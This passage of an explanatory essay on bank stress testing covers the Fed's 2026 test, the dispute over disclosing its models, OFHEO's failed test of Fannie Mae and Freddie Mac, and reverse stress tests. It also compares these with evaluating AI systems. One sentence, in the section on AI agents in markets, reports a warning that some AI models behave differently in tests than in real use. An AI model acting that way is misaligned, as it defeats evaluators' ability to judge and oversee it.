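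A supervisor can pool data from several countries to cover a wider range of conditions. Unemployment passed 25% in Greece and Spain in the early 2010s, so data from the whole euro area includes a slump far worse than any in recent German data. The forest can then predict high default rates for Germany, but this requires assuming that German borrowers would behave like Greek and Spanish ones, despite different laws, savings and welfare payments. More flexible models also do not settle which response to the economy is right, as in Zhao and colleagues' comparison of credit-card models.

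A random forest is probably most useful as a check on the regression. If their predictions differ within the historical range, the analyst may have left an interaction out of the regression, but differences outside that range mostly reflect how each method extrapolates.

### Setting prices and defaults directly

Eight of the 32 banks trade heavily in shares, bonds and derivatives. Market prices can collapse in days, long before unemployment rises, so the Fed calculates these banks' trading losses from an added global market shock rather than from the recession. The shock is a long list of sudden changes in share prices, exchange rates, interest rates, commodity prices and credit spreads. The Fed applies these changes to the positions each bank held on 17 October 2025 and counts the whole loss in the first quarter of the test.

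This shock is a condition perturbation. It sets the price of oil, so nobody has to estimate what 10% unemployment would do to that price.

The market shock doesn't have to be consistent with the recession in the main scenario. In the main scenario, inflation falls and the 10-year Treasury yield drops by 1.8 points. In the market shock, investors expect high inflation to persist, as in the oil crisis of the 1970s, and Treasury yields and commodity prices rise sharply. A bank's results include losses from both, although it is hard to imagine both happening together in one economy. It makes sense to accept this inconsistency because a trading desk that loses money only when interest rates rise would look safe in a test where they only fall. Yields fell in the 2025 market shock, so a bank with the same positions could have done well one year and badly the next.

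Setting prices directly removes one source of error, but the Fed still needs a model to choose the size of each price change, and it has to assume how long a bank would take to sell or hedge its positions. It uses one month for assets that are easy to sell, such as government bonds, and three months for some that are not. The Fed notes that before the 2008 crisis, analysts would probably have considered top-rated private mortgage securities highly liquid, but buyers became scarce during the crisis. It also notes that the price moves in municipal bonds in March and April 2020 would have seemed unprecedented in any earlier shock. A test limited to price changes that had happened before would have missed them.

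The counterparty component requires ten banks, the eight large traders plus BNY Mellon and State Street, to each assume that its largest trading partner defaults unexpectedly. Suppose a bank's model puts the chance of such a default at 0.1%, and the default would cost $2 billion. The expected loss is only $2 million, but the Fed in effect replaces the 0.1% with 100%, and the bank has to absorb the full $2 billion. This works as an output perturbation because it overrides the model's estimate and traces the consequences, so the result doesn't depend on whether the 0.1% was accurate.

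The bank receives the $2 billion only if its counterparty pays, however. The Fed revalues each bank's contracts and collateral under the market shock, then selects the counterparty whose default would cause the largest loss. The selection excludes the United States, other governments with high credit ratings, several international bodies, and qualifying central counterparties, which are clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers. The test therefore doesn't show how a bank would cope if a major clearing house failed.

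Together, the two direct probes produced $37 billion of losses, about 5% of the total for all 32 banks. They matter much more to some banks than to others. At Deutsche Bank's US arm, they cost about $1.0 billion, more than the $0.8 billion it had to set aside for loan losses.

### From losses to capital

Banks keep earning money in a recession, so the Fed also projects their revenue. It estimates that the 32 banks would earn $719 billion over nine quarters after expenses, which include $211 billion for fraud, lawsuits, computer failures and similar events.

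| Item | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue minus expenses | 719.0 |
| Money set aside for loan losses | −634.7 |
| Trading and counterparty losses | −37.1 |
| Credit losses on investment securities | −6.5 |
| Other losses, such as on loans held at market value | −39.5 |
| **Income before tax** | **1.2** |

Losses nearly cancel out earnings, but a bank also has to get through the worst quarter. The Fed therefore tracks a ratio in every quarter,

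$$\text{CET1 ratio}=\frac{\text{common equity tier 1 capital}}{\text{risk-weighted assets}}.$$

Common equity tier 1 is the highest-quality capital, mainly shareholders' investment and retained profits. Risk-weighted assets count risky loans more heavily than safe ones, and the Fed assumes that they stay roughly constant. The 32 banks start with about $1.6 trillion of this capital, equal to 12.8% of their combined risk-weighted assets. This ratio falls to 11.2% in the fourth quarter of the test and recovers to 12.7% by the end. Every bank stays above the required 4.5%, though First Citizens falls from 11.2% to 6.7%.

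The Federal Reserve (2026) announced in June that the results confirmed large banks could withstand a severe recession and keep lending. That conclusion depends heavily on the loan-loss projections being about right. If loan losses were 20% higher than projected, banks would lose another $125 billion, which would lower the ratio by about one percentage point before tax.

The result also depends on revenue. The fall of 1.6 points was smaller than the 1.8 points of the 2025 test, even though the scenario had harsher changes in share prices, corporate bond spreads and commercial property. According to the Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables*, higher loan losses and smaller gains on securities each subtracted 0.2 points, but higher net interest income (what banks earn on loans and securities minus what they pay for funding) added 0.5. In its introduction to the results, the Federal Reserve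 (2026) says that its models project stronger interest income under stress when banks' recent interest income has been strong. Part of the improvement therefore comes from projecting a good recent record into a recession. That may be justified, since a bank with more loans does collect more interest, but a good year is not itself evidence that the income would continue in a recession. The two tests also covered different sets of banks, 22 in 2025 and 32 in 2026.

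### Working around a thin record

Supervisors know that one deep recession provides little data for fitting a model, and they have several ways to compensate. The simplest is to set floors, or minimum levels of severity, for the test scenario. The guide for unemployment requires a peak of at least 10% under current conditions, which keeps the test from being too mild after a long boom. The guide for the VIX, an index of expected share-price volatility, requires a rise of at least 10 points even if markets are already volatile when the test starts.

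Stress tests use fixed assumptions where the data may not support an estimate. According to its account of the 2026 methods, the Federal Reserve assumes that banks lose 50% of the debt when a borrower defaults on a loan held at market value, a figure it based on past recoveries. A constant is easy to understand and hard to overfit, but it can't rise in a slump, when many lenders may be trying to sell the same collateral.

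Expert judgement fills other gaps. Until 2026 the Fed's staff adjusted the output of their economic model by hand to fit the scenario's story, and they still choose values within the guides' ranges. As a general principle of conservatism, the Fed also prefers the more pessimistic of two reasonable assumptions. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, defends this principle in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). He points out that the test treats each bank separately and so leaves out the contagion that would follow if several large banks got into trouble together. Pessimistic assumptions elsewhere make up for some of this, but nobody knows how much, and a margin for contagion in the mortgage model does nothing for a bank with few mortgages.

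Supervisors can also use more than one set of models. The Fed runs its own models for the official results, while many large banks must run separate stress tests with theirs. In the European Union, the official figures start with banks' projections of their own losses under a common scenario. The European Banking Authority limits what the banks may assume, and supervisors such as the European Central Bank challenge the projections using their own models. The Bank of England also starts with banks' projections and adjusts them using its own models and judgement.

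Banks know their borrowers better than a supervisor does, but they gain from optimistic answers, so European supervisors impose caps and floors on their estimates. The Fed's models treat banks consistently but can fail to capture what is unusual about one of them. A large gap between a bank's estimate and its supervisor's is a useful warning, but a small gap is less reassuring because both estimates are probably based on the 2008 crisis.

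### The dispute over publishing the test

The Fed normally uses each bank's projected fall in capital to set its stress capital buffer, which is capital required on top of the 4.5% minimum. A model that projects larger losses therefore costs a bank money, and for years banks could not see full details of the models. *Fed’s Stress-Test Transparency Proposals Seen as ‘Step in the Right Direction’* (Hintze, 2026) reports that the biggest banks had long wanted disclosure. An industry lawsuit added pressure, and PwC's *Our Take* (2025) reports that the Fed promised in a joint court motion to disclose its models and invite comments on them.

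In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) proposed to do so and asked for comments on its models, its rules for designing scenarios and the 2026 scenarios. Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), a law firm, reports that the Board approved the proposals by 6 votes to 1, with Barr voting against. The Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Tests 2026* page now links to documents on its models of credit risk, market risk, operational risk and bank revenue, and to a spreadsheet of every market shock.

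The case for publishing the models rests on fairness and accuracy. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, acknowledged that litigation threats had prompted the reforms, but argued that they were needed anyway because the old process was opaque, gave volatile results and offered banks no appeal. On accuracy, American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models* quotes Governor Stephen Miran as saying that the test had never faced the rigorous scrutiny that disclosure would bring. This is a strong point for anyone worried about thin records, because outsiders may notice an assumption that makes no sense or have data that the Fed lacks.

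Barr's main objection is that banks will adapt to a test they can read. They could buy assets whose risk the published models underestimate, make their balance sheets look safer just before the test date, or arrange temporary hedges that would be impossible to keep in a real crisis. For example, the test assumes a fixed 50% loss on defaulted loans that were held at market value. Suppose a bank is considering $1 billion of loans held at market value, and privately expects 10% to default and to lose 70% of the debt. It expects to lose $70 million, but the formula gives only $50 million. The bank therefore has a reason to prefer these loans to others whose losses the formula estimates correctly. If many banks make the same choice, the whole system becomes exposed to the same error. The Lucas critique thus applies to the test itself, because publishing the rule changes the behaviour that the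 model's coefficients describe.

He also expects comments to be one-sided, because banks will object to assumptions that raise their capital requirements and keep quiet about those that are too generous. One case offers a little evidence for both sides. After Morgan Stanley asked the Fed to reconsider its capital buffer, the Fed lowered its assumed loss on defaulted loans held at market value for the 2026 test, and said it had calibrated the new figure to historical recoveries. A supporter of disclosure can call this the correction of an error. Barr could reply that the bank found an error that was costing it money, and that banks have no such incentive to report errors that save them money.

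Barr also criticised the proposed models themselves. He calculated that the new models of credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion, in the 2024 and 2025 tests. The total fall in capital ratios in the 2025 test was 1.8 points, so a choice between defensible models can change the result by more than half as much as the simulated recession does. The Fed expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of this increase, but Barr doubted the offset would last because the new revenue model relies partly on banks' own estimates.

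One proposed change was to drop regional variation in mortgage losses. Suppose homeowners default in large numbers only when house prices fall by more than 40%, and prices fall by 50% in half the country and by 10% in the other half. A regional model predicts heavy losses in the first half, but a model that uses only the national average, a 30% fall, predicts almost none.

The 2026 test gives little evidence on whether banks will game the published version. In February, the Federal Reserve (2026) voted to keep existing buffers until 2027, so a bank had less to gain from doing well. Bowman said waiting would let the Fed correct any deficiencies that public comments revealed. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026), Governor Barr dissented again and called the frozen buffers outdated. According to PwC, he would have preferred to end the link between test results and buffers,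 with regulation setting standard buffers and particular banks holding extra capital where necessary. Banks would then have much less reason to game the test, and the Fed would be freer to change it.

The Federal Reserve (2026) finalised the changes on 30 September 2026, again by a vote of 6 to 1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). A Brazilian news report, TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, gives further details. The Fed will invite comments every year on its scenarios and on any major change to its models. From 2028 it will average each bank's results over two years. It expects the reforms together to cut year-to-year swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing their total. Barr said the final rule would significantly weaken the test.

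One of the changes makes it harder for banks to game the test with hedges. Banks with large trading operations will face two market shocks each year, and the Fed will count whichever causes a bank the larger loss. A hedge that pays out only if interest rates rise will be of little use if rates fall in the other shock. This change does not help with loans, where the translation models are now public. To find out whether Barr is right, the Fed could compare banks' holdings on the test date with their holdings a month later, and check whether banks are moving into loans for which its models predict smaller losses than the banks' own models do.

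## How bank stress tests are checked and where they failed

A stress test projects what would happen in a scenario that almost never occurs. The Fed projected $625 billion of loan losses for a recession with 10% unemployment. If unemployment stays near 4.5%, banks' reported losses over the next two years will not show whether that figure was right. Similarly, another year of 5% unemployment would not show which of the lender's linear, curved and tree models is right about 10% unemployment.

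An actual severe recession differs from the test scenario. House prices may fall further and interest rates may fall less, and banks will have made new loans since the test. If the test projected losses that were too low, the cause could be a mild scenario, a bad model for translating the scenario into losses, or an outdated list of loans. An analyst can separate these causes by running the old model on the actual path of house prices and unemployment, then comparing its output with actual losses on the same loans. That requires a recession, so validators mostly rely on other checks.

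### Four checks on a model

Current US practice follows *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued in 2026 to replace the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, but regulators can still act against unsafe practices that result from managing models poorly.

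In a review of assumptions, experts examine the design, data and judgements behind a model. SR 26-2 describes this as part of checking "conceptual soundness". It recommends reviewers who know the subject, are independent, and have enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. They don't need outcome data, so the review works as well for a severe scenario as for a calm year. A reviewer might object that a model assumes a bank can sell repossessed houses at normal prices while every other bank is selling too. The review may not show how large the resulting error is in dollars, and it is unlikely to catch an assumption that the whole profession shares.

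Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's prediction changes when an assumption changes. SR 26-2 doesn't use the term, but it includes comparing alternative assumptions among its examples of model testing. Suppose the lender raises the slope of its linear model from 0.5 to 0.6. The predicted default rate rises by 0.2 points at 6% unemployment and by 0.6 points at 10%, so an error in the slope changes the prediction three times as much in the scenario as at the edge of the record. But the model is still a straight line. To match the curved model's 7.4% at 10% unemployment, its slope would have to be 0.9, which implies a default rate of 3.8% at 6% unemployment. The recorded rate is 3.0%, so the analyst would reject that slope and never consider a 7.4% default rate.

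Comparing the linear model with the curved one would reveal the problem immediately. But several models can fail at once because they share data, assumptions or methods, and SR 26-2 advises banks to assess this risk.

Outcomes analysis, which includes back-testing, is the only one of these checks that uses real results. It can catch a model that has started to drift, but it mostly tests models under ordinary conditions. A bank with forty quarters of data may have only six from a recession, all from the same one, so they are close to a single observation of how the model performs in a recession.

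According to SR 26-2, material risk can remain after rigorous validation, and even a sound model with accurate outputs can be high-risk if a bank misuses it. Applying a model to conditions its data never covered may be such a misuse.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

One US stress test was followed by the kind of crisis it was designed for. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy and guarantee home loans, and by mid-2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages. From 2002 their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), required them to hold enough capital to survive ten years of stress. Both companies reported more capital than required in all 24 quarters that the rule was in force. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

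In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) reconstructed part of the stress test that the regulator OFHEO used for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. This part covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about 75% of the companies' business. They first gave OFHEO's published model the actual house prices and interest rates, so that any errors could not be due to a mild scenario. The model predicted slightly too few defaults from 2002 to 2006, and then its errors grew sharply. The actual two-year default rate was about 2.0% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008, while the model predicted about 0.5% for both.

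OFHEO estimated the model on loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. When Frame and his co-authors re-estimated it every quarter on the previous seven years of data, its errors after 2006 fell by about half. In the data from before 2000, a borrower with a deposit of less than 10% was about four times as likely to default as one with a deposit above 40%. By the end of 2008, the ratio in the re-estimated model was 16.

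The economists then added credit scores, loan documentation, local unemployment and county-level house prices. When forecasting one quarter ahead, this extended model predicted the surge in defaults in 2006 and 2007 but predicted too many defaults afterwards. Unemployment and county house prices accounted for most of the difference. This gives some support to Barr's objection to removing regional variation from the Fed's mortgage model.

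The scenario was a separate problem. OFHEO used the path of house prices in Texas and three neighbouring states from 1984 to 1993, which fell by 11% from peak to trough, compared with almost 18% nationally after 2006. Prices in OFHEO's scenario also rose by 2% over the first ten quarters. Loans are most likely to default in their first few years, so the scenario had prices rising when recent loans were most at risk.

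The table shows when each model's projected losses would have exceeded the legal minimum capital for guaranteed loans, 0.45% of their value.

| Model | With OFHEO's scenario | With the actual fall in house prices |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Refitted every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Almost a year earlier |
| Refitted, with extra variables | Second quarter of 2007 | By the third quarter of 2006 |

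A harsher scenario alone would have brought the warning forward by three quarters, and a better model alone by five. Both together would have given two years' notice. Frame and colleagues criticise the scenario less than the model, because a national fall in prices on that scale had no precedent in the data, and a scenario severe enough to make failure impossible might cost more than it saves. They do criticise the scenario's assumption that prices would rise at first.

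One possible reason OFHEO left the model unchanged is that the law required it to publish every detail, which made changes cumbersome. This drawback of disclosure is separate from Barr's worry about gaming, and the Fed will have to keep updating its models under its new rules on public comment to avoid the same problem.

Even the best of these reconstructions gave no warning before 2006, because the test covered only loans that the companies already held. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007. Taken literally, the results imply that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital, which the economists find implausible. A government review in 2002 had advised against including future loans because it considered this too speculative. It would have meant guessing how many loans the companies would buy and how risky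 they would be.

The reconstruction also benefits from hindsight, because Frame and colleagues chose the extra variables after the crisis. A regulator in 2005 might have chosen others. Responding to an earlier warning by forcing the companies to shrink or raise their fees in late 2006 would also have made mortgages harder to get as the market began to decline.

### Similar accuracy, different shortfalls

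Refitting a model helps only if the data can identify which model to refit. *On a quest for robustness* (Siemsen and Vilsmeier, 2018), a discussion paper from Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, stress-tested over 1,500 German banks with many translation models and found that models with similar predictive power could imply very different capital shortfalls.

They blame short records and economic variables that move together. If GDP has always fallen when unemployment has risen, past data cannot show which of them a model should use. The choice matters in a scenario like the Fed's for 2026, where the two move less closely together.

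The table shows the range of predictions for one example sector, in which 2.5% of borrowers defaulted at the start.

| Models included | Change in default probability | Default probability under stress |
|---|---|---|
| All models | −90% to +7,000% | 0.25% to over 100% |
| Statistically and economically plausible models | +20% to +500% | 3% to 15% |
| Plausible models that also agree with a structural benchmark | +60% to +150% | 4% to 6.25% |

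The top of the first range is impossible, since it would mean more defaults than borrowers. The range in the second row is more troubling, because those models had all passed the usual checks. Projected losses are proportional to the default probability, so the highest projected loss would be five times the lowest.

To narrow the range, Siemsen and Vilsmeier propose discarding models that conflict with a benchmark from economic theory, then averaging the rest, with more weight on those that forecast better on data they were not fitted to. Their benchmark comes from the Merton–Vasicek model, in which a borrower defaults when the value of their assets falls too low, and one common factor $z$ affects all borrowers. In its standard form, if $p$ is the average default probability, then in an economy of condition $z$ it becomes

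$$PD(z)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)-\sqrt{\rho}\,z}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\rho$ measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together. The analyst works out how rare the scenario is by historical standards and sets $z$ to an equally rare value.

This replaces a fitted slope with a theory of why people default, which is an improvement when the scenario lies outside the historical record. But the theory's inputs are also uncertain. With $p=2.5\%$ and a recession as bad as the worst year in a hundred ($z=-2.33$), the formula gives a default probability of 12.5% if $\rho$ is 0.15 and 7.0% if it is 0.05. The analyst also has to assume how often a scenario worse than anything on record would occur, because there is no observed frequency to use.

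The benchmark halved the median fall in banks' capital ratios, from 5.0 to 2.5 percentage points, and cut the total capital shortfall by 70%. A narrower range isn't necessarily more accurate, and here the estimates depended mostly on the method used to narrow it. The safer part of the proposal is to judge a bank on the full range of results from plausible models instead of the result from a single model.

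Grundke, Pliszka and Tuchscherer (2019) reached a similar result with US consumer loans in a second Bundesbank paper, *Model and estimation risk in credit risk stress tests*. They varied one standard model in ways that practitioners would accept. An economic shock raised the default probability by 20% to 80%, depending on the version. Forecasts without a shock differed less, and no version was consistently the most accurate on data not used to fit it. The researchers point out that a bank has an incentive to pick the version that makes it look best, although they know of no evidence on whether banks do so in stress tests.

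### Poor forecasts and useful plans

The broadest criticism came from three economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. In *Stress-testing macro stress testing* (Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, 2012), they wrote that they knew of no test of a whole financial system before the 2008 crisis that had detected the growing danger. On 19 August 2008 the International Monetary Fund reported that stress tests suggested Iceland's banking system was resilient. The country's three largest banks collapsed within two months.

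They argue that such failures were to be expected. Most models use responses roughly proportional to the shock, estimated mainly from calm periods, and leave out much of the feedback by which one bank's forced sales hurt the next. In the models, crises also follow a large economic shock, but across 43 banking crises in 30 countries, the crisis usually began before output fell significantly. A shock of ordinary size can break a fragile system, and the system looks strongest when it is most fragile, because rising house prices and easy credit keep defaults low.

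New products make this worse, because analysts have to use data from other products instead. Before the crisis, many treated bonds backed by mortgages and other loans as if they were company bonds with the same credit rating. The BIS economists recreated such a test, assuming the highest default rates ever recorded for company bonds and price falls three times as large as those in the worst year since 1990. For every rating except the top one, the projected losses were still much smaller than the actual ones. The Swiss bank UBS's internal models treated its riskiest positions as fully hedged, so even a test that used the actual crisis as its scenario would have shown no problem.

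Alfaro and Drehmann's *Macro stress tests and crises* (2009), a larger historical comparison, found that scenarios based on past data were nearly always too mild unless the economy was already weak. It also found that the statistical relationships in the models tended to break down.

Borio and his co-authors nevertheless want supervisors to keep running stress tests, because the tests have benefits that don't depend on an accurate loss forecast. A test forces economists, loan officers and risk managers to agree on what a recession would do to a particular loan book, and it has led institutions to collect data they used to throw away. Adding up the banks' answers also exposes contradictions, such as several banks each expecting to gain market share in the same recession.

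They also consider the tests effective during a crisis, when supervisors already know what has gone wrong. The main example is the US test of 19 large banks in early 2009, which helped restore confidence. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, the legal scholar Kathryn Judge attributes much of that test's credibility to the $700 billion that Congress had already provided. Supervisors could risk finding a weak bank because the Treasury could rescue it. Barr also gives this backstop much of the credit in a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2025).

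A reverse stress test starts from a failure and works back to the conditions that would cause it. This can expose a bad model before a crisis. If a model implies that a bank would fail only at 40% unemployment, the model is probably wrong. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) recommends that supervisors use reverse stress tests more.

The defence is convincing when a stress test is used to find missing data or plan a rescue, but not when it is used to declare a system safe in good times. The Fed's test also sets capital requirements, so an error of one percentage point costs a bank money or leaves it short of capital. Better discussion among supervisors does not make up for that. Borio and colleagues suggest using tougher scenarios when credit and property prices have risen unusually fast, which would help with timing but would not fix a model like the one at UBS.

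### What carries over to testing an AI model

Judge wrote her account for a Microsoft programme, *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*. Her point about the backstop also applies to AI developers. A company that has promised customers a launch date and has no plan for a failed safety test has a reason to choose an easy test. It can test honestly more easily if it decides beforehand how it will respond to a failure, such as by delaying the release or granting the system fewer permissions. Judge also notes that the separate tests banks run on themselves show how well each bank manages risk. An AI developer's own tests and an outside evaluator's could complement each other in the same way.

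The Fannie Mae case suggests distinguishing two kinds of error. If an AI agent misbehaves after passing its tests, the test conditions may have been too mild, or the evaluator may have misjudged how the agent would respond to conditions like those in the tests. Rerunning the same agent under the conditions recorded when it misbehaved can help evaluators tell which error occurred. Bank supervisors lack this option because they cannot rerun a recession. Evaluators also face OFHEO's problem with future loans, because customers may connect an agent to tools that did not exist when it was tested.

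US bank regulators have not settled how their own checks should apply to generative and agentic AI. The guidance in SR 26-2 covers conventional machine learning, such as a random forest that predicts loan defaults. It excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to choose suitable controls under their general risk management. A language model that drafts loan decisions would therefore fall outside the guidance, even if it influenced the same lending as the random forest. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces plans to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

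A language model's assumptions are harder to review than a regression's, because nobody wrote most of them down. SR 26-2 allows validators of complex models to rely more on measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models. Comparing language models has the same weakness already seen in banking, since models trained on much of the same text may share faults.

### Testing the financial system against AI

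A bank could validate its own trading agent and still suffer in a crash caused by many agents acting alike. CNA reported in April 2026 that the Bank of England was running scenario analysis and simulations, focusing on whether AI agents might "herd", or all sell at once, when markets are under stress. Deputy governor Sarah Breeden described the work in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, which had accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened.

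Suppose 100 funds each use an agent that sells once prices have fallen by a set amount, and each sale lowers prices by another 0.1 percentage points. If every agent sells at a 5% fall, a 5% fall triggers all of them and becomes a 15% fall. If their thresholds instead start at 5% and rise in steps of 0.2 points, the first sale takes the fall to 5.1%, too little to trigger the second, and the selling stops. The agent that sells at 5% is identical in both markets, so testing it alone would not reveal the difference between them.

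Researchers can impose a price fall in a simulated market and observe how AI agents affect one another. This is a condition perturbation applied to a group of agents, and its result depends on how closely the simulated agents and market resemble real ones. Breeden (2026) returned to the subject in June in *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers. According to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, the Bank is working with the BIS and the Bundesbank to study whether agents cause herding and whether regulators need "circuit breakers or kill switches" to halt trading. Such a switch could limit the damage even if nobody had predicted which agents would fail.

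Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that turmoil caused by AI is one option for the Bank of England's next stress test of the whole financial system, though the Bank has not decided. Its current exercise, on private markets, already includes a fall in the value of AI companies. That scenario tests whether lenders and investors could absorb losses on AI shares, and it would be just as relevant if none of them used AI.

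The Bank of England's concern about AI agents grew during 2026. In April its Financial Policy Committee judged that firms were not yet using agents in ways that threatened the whole financial system. In June Breeden warned that some models behave differently in tests than in real use, which would weaken a market simulation as much as a test of one agent. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, cites recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

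## Choosing between translated inputs and direct perturbation

A probe is reliable if its result matches what happens after the real change. Bank supervisors can rarely check this, but people who test AI systems sometimes can. For example, they can run a medical image classifier on imitation X-rays, then on real ones from a new scanner, and compare the results. A probe can correctly show that a classifier will get worse, and even which of several classifiers will get worse the most, but give a very inaccurate estimate of the size of the drop.

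### Where the errors come from

In a translated-input probe, let $\hat x$ be the inputs that the analyst derives from the scenario, and $x$ the inputs that the real change would produce. Let $f$ be the system's prediction and $y$ the outcome that would really follow. The error in the answer has two parts:

$$f(\hat x)-y=\underbrace{\big[f(\hat x)-f(x)\big]}_{\text{translation error}}+\underbrace{\big[f(x)-y\big]}_{\text{system error}}.$$

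Suppose a credit model predicts that 2% of applicants who earn more than $20,000 will default, and 30% of those who earn less. All of the lender's applicants earn $50,000. An analyst translates a recession into a 5% fall in average income and subtracts $2,500 from each income, so the model still predicts 2%. But in a real recession, one applicant in twenty might lose their whole income while the others lose nothing. Average income would still fall by 5%, but the model would predict 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%. The translation gets the average right but leaves out 1.4 percentage points of predicted defaults. If 4% of applicants then default, the other 0.6 points are the model's own error.

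Those two errors are in the same direction. In other cases they can cancel, and the probe then gives the right answer by luck and may fail in the next scenario.

An output perturbation avoids translation error because the testers choose the output themselves, though they still need to calculate its consequences correctly. But because they overwrite the system's response, they can't see what it would have been. Suppose the lender uses an AI system to approve loans. Setting the default rate to 6% shows what that rate would cost on today's loans, but not whether the AI system would have kept approving new ones as unemployment rose.

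A condition perturbation keeps that response. The testers could run the approval system in a simulated recession, with applicants who have lost their jobs and repayment data that arrives months late, and count the loans it approves. The simulation must be realistic in every respect that affects the system's decisions, and the testers may not know what those are.

The boundary between direct perturbation and translation isn't sharp, since anyone who builds a simulated recession is also deciding what a recession would look like to the system. But some conditions need very little guesswork. For example, disconnecting a data feed in a test is almost the same event as losing it in use.

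### What the lender can afford to lose

The lender with $10 billion of loans has three default models that agree on past data. We now assume that it loses 40% of the balance on each default, rather than 50% as before, and holds a $250 million buffer to absorb losses. The table shows the results for a scenario with 10% unemployment.

| Default model | Predicted default rate | Loss | Buffer left |
|---|---|---|---|
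| Tree | 3.0% | $120 million | $130 million |
| Linear | 5.0% | $200 million | $50 million |
| Curved | 7.4% | $296 million | None ($46 million short) |

The lender survives under two of the models and fails under the other.

Working backwards avoids the disagreement. With amounts in millions of dollars, the buffer runs out at the default rate $d$ that satisfies

$$10{,}000\times 0.4\times d=250,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=6.25\%.$$

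This calculation does not use unemployment, so the answer is the same whichever model is right. The answer would also hold if defaults rose for a reason nobody had modelled, such as a new law that made it easier to avoid repaying a debt.

The calculation still depends on assumptions. If the lender loses 50% on each default instead of 40%, the buffer runs out at a default rate of 5%. If the AI system keeps approving loans during the recession and the total grows to $12 billion, the buffer runs out at about 5.2%. Testers who perturb the output can easily miss the second possibility because they have held the loan book fixed.

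To find the unemployment rate at which the default rate would reach 6.25%, the lender again needs a translation model. The curved model gives about 9.2% and the linear model gives 12.5%. The tree never reaches 6.25%, because it can't predict a default rate above 3%. These results are as far apart as before, but the lender now has an easier question, since it only has to find out whether defaults would pass 6.25%. Evidence from another country's recession might settle that even if it left the exact rate uncertain.

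### Reverse stress tests

The lender has carried out a simple reverse stress test by working back from an empty buffer to the default rate that would cause it. UK banks have a legal duty to run such tests. *Reverse Stress Testing* (2015), a rule of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), requires a firm to identify circumstances that would make its business plan unviable and assess how likely they are. If the risk is unacceptably high, the firm must act to prevent or reduce it. A PRA supervisory statement (2023) defines failure as the point at which the market loses confidence in the firm, which may come before the money runs out. If the lender's investors would withdraw their funds once it had lost $200 million, it would fail at a default rate of 5%, the rate the linear model predicts for 10% unemployment.

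Many combinations of events can cause the same loss, so analysts usually look for the most likely one. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) describes the main approach as finding the most probable combination of risk factors, given that losses exceed a threshold. A formula exists for the simplest case, in which the factors follow a normal distribution and the loss is proportional to each of them. Let $z$ measure how many standard deviations each factor is from its average, $a$ the extra loss from one standard deviation of each, and $\Sigma$ the correlations between the factors. The most likely way to reach an extra loss of $\ell$ is

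$$z^*=\frac{\ell\,\Sigma a}{a^{\top}\Sigma a}.$$

For example, suppose the lender loses $100 million in an ordinary year, so an extra $150 million would use up the buffer. A one-standard-deviation rise in unemployment adds $30 million to losses, and a one-standard-deviation fall in house prices adds $40 million. If the two are independent, the most likely failure combines a rise in unemployment of 1.8 standard deviations with a fall in house prices of 2.4. The chance of a loss at least this large is about 0.14%. If the two instead have a correlation of 0.5, the most likely failure is similar, at 2.0 and 2.2 standard deviations, but the chance of such a loss is about 0.7%, five times as high.

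Analysts estimate such correlations from past data, as *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (2026) proposes, but the correlations may change in a crisis. This makes the PRA's requirement to assess likelihood harder to meet than its requirement to identify what would cause a failure. Researchers developed these methods mainly for portfolios of traded assets, where price changes lead directly to losses. Losses on loans also depend on how borrowers react.

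Past data may not include a loss as large as the one analysts want to study. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (2026) proposes pushing observed cases to more extreme levels while preserving the combinations of factors that drive large losses. In experiments on two model financial networks, the method reproduced the distribution of severe losses. But it assumes that extreme losses have the same causes as large ones. A crisis with a new cause, such as lenders no longer screening their borrowers, would violate that assumption.

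### The smallest reweighting that causes a failure

A reverse stress test looks for scenarios that lead to one bad outcome. Reverse sensitivity testing instead asks what would have to change for bad outcomes to become more likely. Pesenti, Millossovich and Tsanakas (2018), in *Reverse sensitivity testing*, divide it into three steps:

1. The analyst chooses a change in the output that would cause a problem, such as a higher chance of a large loss.
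2. The analyst finds the smallest reweighting of the existing scenarios that produces this change.
3. The analyst compares each input's distribution before and after the reweighting. A large change means that the output is highly sensitive to that input.

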